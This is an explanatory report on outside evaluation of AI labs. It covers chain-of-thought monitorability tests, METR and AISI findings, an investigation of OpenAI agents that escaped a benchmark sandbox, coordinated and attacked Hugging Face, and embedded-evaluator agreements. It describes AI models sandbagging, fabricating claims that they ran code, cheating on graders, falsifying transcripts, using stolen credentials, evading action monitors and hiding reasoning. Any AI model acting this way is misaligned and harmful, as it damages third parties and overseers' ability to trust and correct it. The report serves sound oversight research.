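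- **Outcome:** The researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is called g-mean². In its basic form, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is a simple product:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of other cases it clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

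In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. But scores were very low on a test of whether models reveal that they are flattering the user, even though monitors could read the reasoning.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy." These questions helped the monitor more when it could read the reasoning behind the new answer and not just the answer. An outsider with chat access can ask the same question but sees only the answer.

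The study did not test the summaries that users see, so it does not show how much information they leave out. OpenAI also warns that models may behave differently in tests than in real use.

In a sandbagging test described in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the monitor seemed to get worse as a model's training progressed. When the researchers looked at individual answers, they found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was losing points for not flagging chance variation as deliberate errors. A new filter now excludes such cases.

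OpenAI has published most of the test data and the scoring code. Outsiders can use them on models with visible reasoning, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, but for a closed model they need the company to supply the raw reasoning text.

### What METR learned from raw reasoning

In 2025, OpenAI gave several outside organizations direct access to GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that this access let them identify sandbagging or scheming that "might only be discernible" in the reasoning, but it doesn't describe any cases. METR, one of the evaluators with this access, found passages in which GPT-5 recognized that it was being tested, and in some of them the model named METR. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, and its final answers may not show that it knows.

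Even with GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, METR could not get a reliable time horizon for the model. It could identify cheating attempts, but its estimates differed more than twentyfold depending on how it counted them. Counting them as failures assumes that the model would have failed without cheating. Leaving them out assumes that those attempts were otherwise like the rest. Counting them as successes measures the ability to cheat as well as to do the task. As in Cursor's audit, the transcripts can't show what the model would have done if cheating had been impossible. To find that out, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

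### Fabrications that were visible in ordinary chat

Some deception can be detected without seeing the model's reasoning. In April 2025, Transluce, the nonprofit that developed Docent, tested a pre-release version of o3 by having both people and an automated investigator talk to it. The model often claimed to have run code to get an answer, although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users challenged these claims, it often made up more details to defend them.

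Transluce could tell from the outputs alone that o3's claims to have run code were false, because o3 had no way to run code. If it had, Transluce would have needed a log of its commands to check each claim. Transluce could only guess why o3 made these claims. One possibility it suggested was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it invented an account when users asked what it had done.

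### What models leave out of their reasoning

A chain of thought can omit some of the computation that produced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Guan and colleagues argue that reasoning can be useful without being complete. If a model skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the reasoning. An omission matters when the monitor can't fill it in, such as when the model doesn't mention a hint.

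Full transcripts also help detect cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it used an AI monitor to search transcripts from its cybersecurity tests. Every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning, and when asked about it afterward, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed many cases that were visible in the actions. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of the analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to theirs.

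Reasoning may become less informative as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often they do this without instructions.

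OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments on training. Better pretraining lets models do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

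If that happens, monitors will have to rely more on actions, which can also be hard to interpret. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what a program can do) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

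## What changed when investigators of the Hugging Face attack received fuller logs?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models exploit software flaws, and meant each one to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI says no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, so some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal OpenAI server. About 700 of them joined the attack, and between July 11 and 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents might be responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

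In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based these counts of agents on OpenAI's own records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organization, joined them as a contractor. They visited OpenAI three times and received more records as the investigation went on. Their work is a natural experiment because the same people investigated the same attack, first with transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later with almost all of the relevant ones.

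### Three visits

The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and from transcripts, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. AI did most of the reading, so the table also includes the limit on how much text the AI could process.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries | AI processing limit (tokens per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 40 million |
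| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they came to a little over 70,000 messages and files.

The full copy of the board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. In their first draft, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the broader data because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

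On the second visit, the investigators had more time with the same transcripts. They worked out what kinds of messages the agents sent, how the agents' conventions for working together had developed, and how the agents reasoned about ethical limits. The investigators still didn't know how sophisticated the cooperation was. This visit is the closest thing to a control, because it shows how much they could learn from more time alone.

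OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps," such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This was a sensible way to start investigating a break-in, but it could easily miss an agent that had spent days on the cheating projects that led to the attack and taken little part in the attack itself.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the name of the message board's location on the server. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. An outsider can work out what this rule would miss, which is much harder with a list of suspicious signs chosen by the company.

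### How the investigators measured what was missing

The message board gave the investigators a way to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI had copied the board separately, so it contained messages from agents whether or not their transcripts were in the set. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each one:

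share of activity covered ≈ messages traced to a transcript / messages sampled

The Food and Drug Administration's files served the same purpose in the study of antidepressant trials.

During the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified who wrote just three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and identified who wrote six. Six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 16% to 68%, so OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of the messages about the attack to the 285 transcripts and, allowing for matches the search had missed, put the share at roughly 30%.

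So even a selection built around the intrusion had left out most of the related activity. The investigators had warned in their second draft that they might be missing important events for this reason. OpenAI invited them back to fix the problem, so the test led directly to the fuller set.

They repeated the test on the final set with 100 new messages. The AI agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. It attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, usually because the transcript ended too early or a system reset had erased part of it. It could not identify the author of the remaining message.

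The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone does not quite support the first figure, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share as low as about 94.5%. Either way, this is a large improvement from 30%.

The test could miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the main board. It starts from messages on that board, and OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because they mentioned it. The investigators found agents communicating elsewhere, including on outside services. They think this was a small share of the total communication, but they looked for it mainly in the transcripts of agents that also used the board.

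### What the fuller set revealed

The most important gain was a chronology of the agents' joint projects. The messages were terse and full of private abbreviations, so the investigators often needed both agents' transcripts to see what the sender was thinking and what the recipient did next. A random 30% of agents' transcripts would contain both sides of only about 9% of exchanges (0.3 × 0.3), while 95% would contain both sides of about 90%. OpenAI didn't select the 285 transcripts at random, so the real figure for them was probably different, but incomplete records are bound to be much worse for studying cooperation than for studying individuals.

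The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking the computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times.

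With nearly complete logs, investigators could trace how the attack came about. Agents set up the main board on July 8 and within hours had found a general way to produce correct answers to ExploitGym tasks without solving them. They believed an automated scorer would disqualify answers obtained this way, so they started several large projects to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these. By the afternoon of July 11, it accounted for about 60% of the traffic on the board.

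One agent, whose name began with "PHASEONE," had coordinated much of the earlier work. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought the word referred to a phase of a project. While active, the agent sent about a tenth of all assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it.

They also discovered that agents had deliberately falsified parts of at least 96 of the transcripts.

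The investigators may have made this last discovery more because they searched better than because they had more data. If falsified records were as common in the earlier set of 285 transcripts, about 21 of those transcripts would have contained them, and an earlier AI search for deception had not found them. The falsifications that the investigators found were small and easy to recognize once someone looked, and they can't rule out that they missed better ones. The agents under investigation had tampered with the raw log, which outsiders usually treat as the standard for checking a summary.

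### Using AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and Semafor put their total length at roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators had six days on site, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one kind of behavior, such as taking part in the attack or trying to deceive people. The model went through each transcript in sections, picked out relevant passages, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up their conclusions in well over a thousand pages. For three of the searches, including the one on large joint projects, the investigators had no time to read much of what the agents wrote.

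The investigators caught some of the agents' mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that they missed other errors. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, though no person could have read the material in the time available.

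Sol also tended to see events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that Sol's account may have made the behavior sound too serious, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

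Sol also had a more basic conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running Sol. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Repeating some of the searches with another company's model would have been a useful check, because that model would be less likely to be biased in the agents' favor.

Some findings are more reliable than others. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned only ten cases. Three to six were genuine, and none of those agents went on to alert anyone. People can read all ten passages, but not everything behind the estimate that 700 agents joined the attack, and checking the ten passages doesn't reveal cases that Sol overlooked. The completeness test has the same weakness because an AI agent did the tracing, but the agent's errors would mostly have made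 the set look less complete than it was.

### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own account on August 26, the same day as the independent one. OpenAI's account was 37 pages long and the independent one was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand, though OpenAI had drawn on their findings.

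The shorter report covers a much longer period. OpenAI traced the first improvised message board to May and disclosed several missed warnings. On June 27, for example, a security tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a server as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these failures. The investigators could not examine them because their terms of reference did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

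OpenAI also looked for causes in past training runs, which the investigators could not do, and found that the main model had sometimes earned rewards for probing systems it was not supposed to touch. In one of the runs that contributed to the model, this behavior became more common as training went on.

OpenAI included much less direct evidence than the investigators did. It quoted one short message from May and made up another as an illustration. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and showed no code, although Hugging Face had included code in its own, shorter account. The investigators printed dozens of messages and passages of reasoning, and described their methods in enough detail for readers to find weaknesses. The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI had mostly repeated what it had already said at a security conference. He considered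 the number of agents involved the biggest revelation in the independent report.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators found that most already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents did look for solutions, but OpenAI's account leaves out the main motive. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive. OpenAI had also not switched on the scorer check that the agents feared, so they could have submitted their answers without attacking.

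The accounts also appear to conflict on whether the agents' tampering worked. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, while the investigators found falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI and the investigators may have been describing different logs or periods. They agree that the agents were trying to fool automated graders and showed little interest in deceiving people.

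OpenAI had every transcript that the investigators had, so unequal access can't explain the disagreement over motive. But without an independent report, readers would have had only OpenAI's version.

The summary did, however, include information that the investigators could not get from their logs. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the server. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said she knew about the later agents' work only from OpenAI's report.

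### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior.

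OpenAI also set the period the transcripts covered. It officially began on June 26, but almost all the transcripts were from July 7 to 13. The investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced the server and erased an earlier message board. They saw none from the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

The investigators couldn't run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but not test whether it would do the same with a solvable task or a different prompt.

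OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted they had worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this worry had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

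Critics thought these terms were far too narrow. They argued that three people could not adequately investigate an event of this size in six days, and that the chosen dates left out both the origins of the agents' cooperation and the later compromise of OpenAI itself. Some refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could decline to invite the same people next time. Unlike embedded evaluators, the team needed a new invitation for each visit.

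METR was more positive. In a statement quoted by Forlini, it thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and the conversations with staff, and said the arrangement set "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. The three visits partly support this view. When the investigators showed that their evidence was incomplete, OpenAI confirmed it with a larger test and supplied about a thousand more transcripts, but it did not widen the questions under investigation. The critics' objection to the scope is therefore stronger than their objection to the redactions, since readers can at least see where the investigators had to paraphrase.

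Besides voluntary access, state officials could also press OpenAI for more information. By the time the reports came out, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company asking for details, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

### What a full inquiry would need

METR published its own requirements on July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. It wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* lists what those researchers would need. The table compares that list with what the team at OpenAI had.

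| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of training data for similar incidents | Nothing |
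| For the deepest inquiries, ablations (removing part of the training data to see how the behavior changes) | Nothing |

METR expects an inquiry on this scale to take weeks or months, and accepts that a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was narrower. It did well on transcripts and interviews, which show what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but it lacked the material that would show why the models behaved this way and whether OpenAI's planned training changes would prevent a repeat.

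## What can evaluators inside AI companies check and publish?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI. Other evaluators have spent weeks or months in 2026 examining AI companies, and some now work in the companies' offices. They see far more than the public does, but they can't publish all of it.

Typically, the evaluator and the company agree on a question, the company supplies material and lets staff answer the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator reaches a conclusion. The company then reads a draft and decides which non-public details the evaluator must remove. It can limit what the public learns by withholding evidence from the evaluator or having it cut from the draft. Readers are more likely to learn about cuts than about withheld evidence, because the evaluator knows what was cut and can often say that cuts were made.

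### One report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was a pilot for assessing whole companies rather than single models at the time of release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents they used internally could start a "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process had four steps:

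1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on it but had no right to approve it.

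METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its access let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier assessments had needed.

Some of the internal evidence could only have come from the companies. They told METR about incidents they had not made public, and METR combined these with published cases and with cheating it had seen in its own tests. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. An outsider can't confirm this by reading the reasoning, since a model trained to write reassuring text might produce much the same words. METR had to rely on the companies' statements, but a false statement to an evaluator would be more serious than silence in a system card.

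METR was unusually open about the pilot's weaknesses. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings looked bad, readers would still have seen a report on four. The unpublished antidepressant trials had the same problem, and METR could solve it by naming the participants before starting.

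The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that nothing else important was missing, but that several interesting supporting details had been removed without a note. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report will be of little help to a regulator who wants to know which of the four has the weakest safeguards.

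### Checking a company's own risk report

METR has also reviewed several risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In these reviews, METR compared a curated summary with some of the evidence behind it.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR received the unredacted report, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It interviewed key employees and asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

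Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions publicly, and METR found them reasonable. They were fairly small and covered things like how the company filtered training data and how its models differed between generations. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4. The estimate stayed secret, but readers learned that METR's conclusion relied on it.

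The review also improved the report before anyone outside saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23, in many cases because Anthropic had fixed the problem. METR still thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning, but agreed that the risk was low.

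METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in March on the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Its main objection was that Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could detect when it was being tested. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the tests had not caught. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

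The review of another Anthropic report, from February, was harsher. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of how its staff used the model, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development (R&D). METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no," and thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse. A small survey is weak evidence even when everyone agrees, because if all 20 people in a random sample say no, about one in seven of their colleagues could still say yes.

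METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. So in both the March and the May review, METR relied partly on what had happened since the model's release. That kind of reassurance isn't available for a model used only inside a company.

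METR published two reviews each of the sabotage report and the February report, one of the version it first received and one of a revised version. This lets readers see what Anthropic changed after criticism. If METR had published only the reviews of the revised versions, there might be no public record of the miscounted answer.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it, since the formal terms show only what Anthropic was allowed to do.

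### A public conclusion with private evidence

METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

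Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

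Internal records helped METR judge whether a change in the trend was lasting or a single jump, which public releases could not settle. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could place unreleased models on the timeline by the date most Anthropic employees got access to them. These newer models made a lasting change look more likely. But METR did not ask to try them, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores.

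Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, say where redactions mattered, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted evidence was hard to describe without revealing it. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because an explanation of why its research sped up could also help a competitor, but the same reason applies to almost any strong evidence about the pace of AI research. Anthropic needed to cut much less from its 2025 sabotage report, where most of the evidence concerned the model's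 behavior and not the company's methods. Outside evaluators may therefore have the most trouble publishing evidence about the pace of research, even when they can see it.

The same access let METR compare the private version of Anthropic's August risk report with the public one. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

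METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." Anthropic's wording was consistent with its estimate but made an uncertain result sound clear, and a reader with only the public report could not have discovered how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

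### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The four include Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models.

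| Agreement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like access for six staff, with company equipment and workspace | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would detect it | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
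| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks with a few models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
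| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the access as a substitute for full publication. Anthropic argues that some information about its safety work would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, then share evidence and conclusions with the public. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that the company can't veto METR's findings, which is a clear improvement on the terms of METR's earlier review.

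OpenAI bases access on what each evaluation needs. Under the general terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Several of the details come from the evaluators.

The most complete account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more material during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

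The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but if it finds a serious problem, only OpenAI and the committee will learn about it from the report.

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects against misunderstandings and office rumors, but it also lets OpenAI block Apollo from publishing a true statement that Apollo has no documents to prove. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

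OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilot may satisfy a separate commitment, the White House Accord, but not the pledge. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the current limits may be temporary.

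### How much access do evaluators need?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A finished model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

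Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which it says a test of a final model could not have caught. This seems right, because most of the agents involved were running an unreleased model. But Apollo's proposed solution, employee-level access for evaluators, might not have prevented the attack either. OpenAI's staff had that access and still let the run continue after an alert in June. An embedded evaluator might have been more suspicious or made the same mistake.

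Outside scrutiny can also help by making a company recheck its own records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling files for METR in August, the company found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Because METR needed a complete set of files, Anthropic had more reason to notice the gap than if it had been preparing only a summary.

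In September, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions:

- **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Variety:** Companies admit several organizations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
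- **Transparency:** Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- **Protection:** Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
- **Access:** Evaluators can reach the same systems, data and people as senior staff who do similar work, except where this would expose customers' data.

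The autumn agreements meet some of these conditions. OpenAI has admitted four organizations, and Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the letter allows. Anthropic had the same right over METR's assessment of its research. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter two months before Transluce announced terms that fall short of it. To get any access, evaluators currently have to accept the terms a company offers, and Transluce at least published the ones it accepted.

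The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points to a different problem, that an evaluator can see a great deal and still be unable to prove much. For example, METR estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI, but called this substantially uncertain. More access would not necessarily have helped, since Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the figure. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said after Anthropic's announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

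### Whether to believe the evaluator

The public still receives a summary under all of these agreements, but an outside evaluator writes it. This makes the summary more credible if the evaluator has less reason than the company to report good news and can say what is missing.

SE Gyges doubts that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

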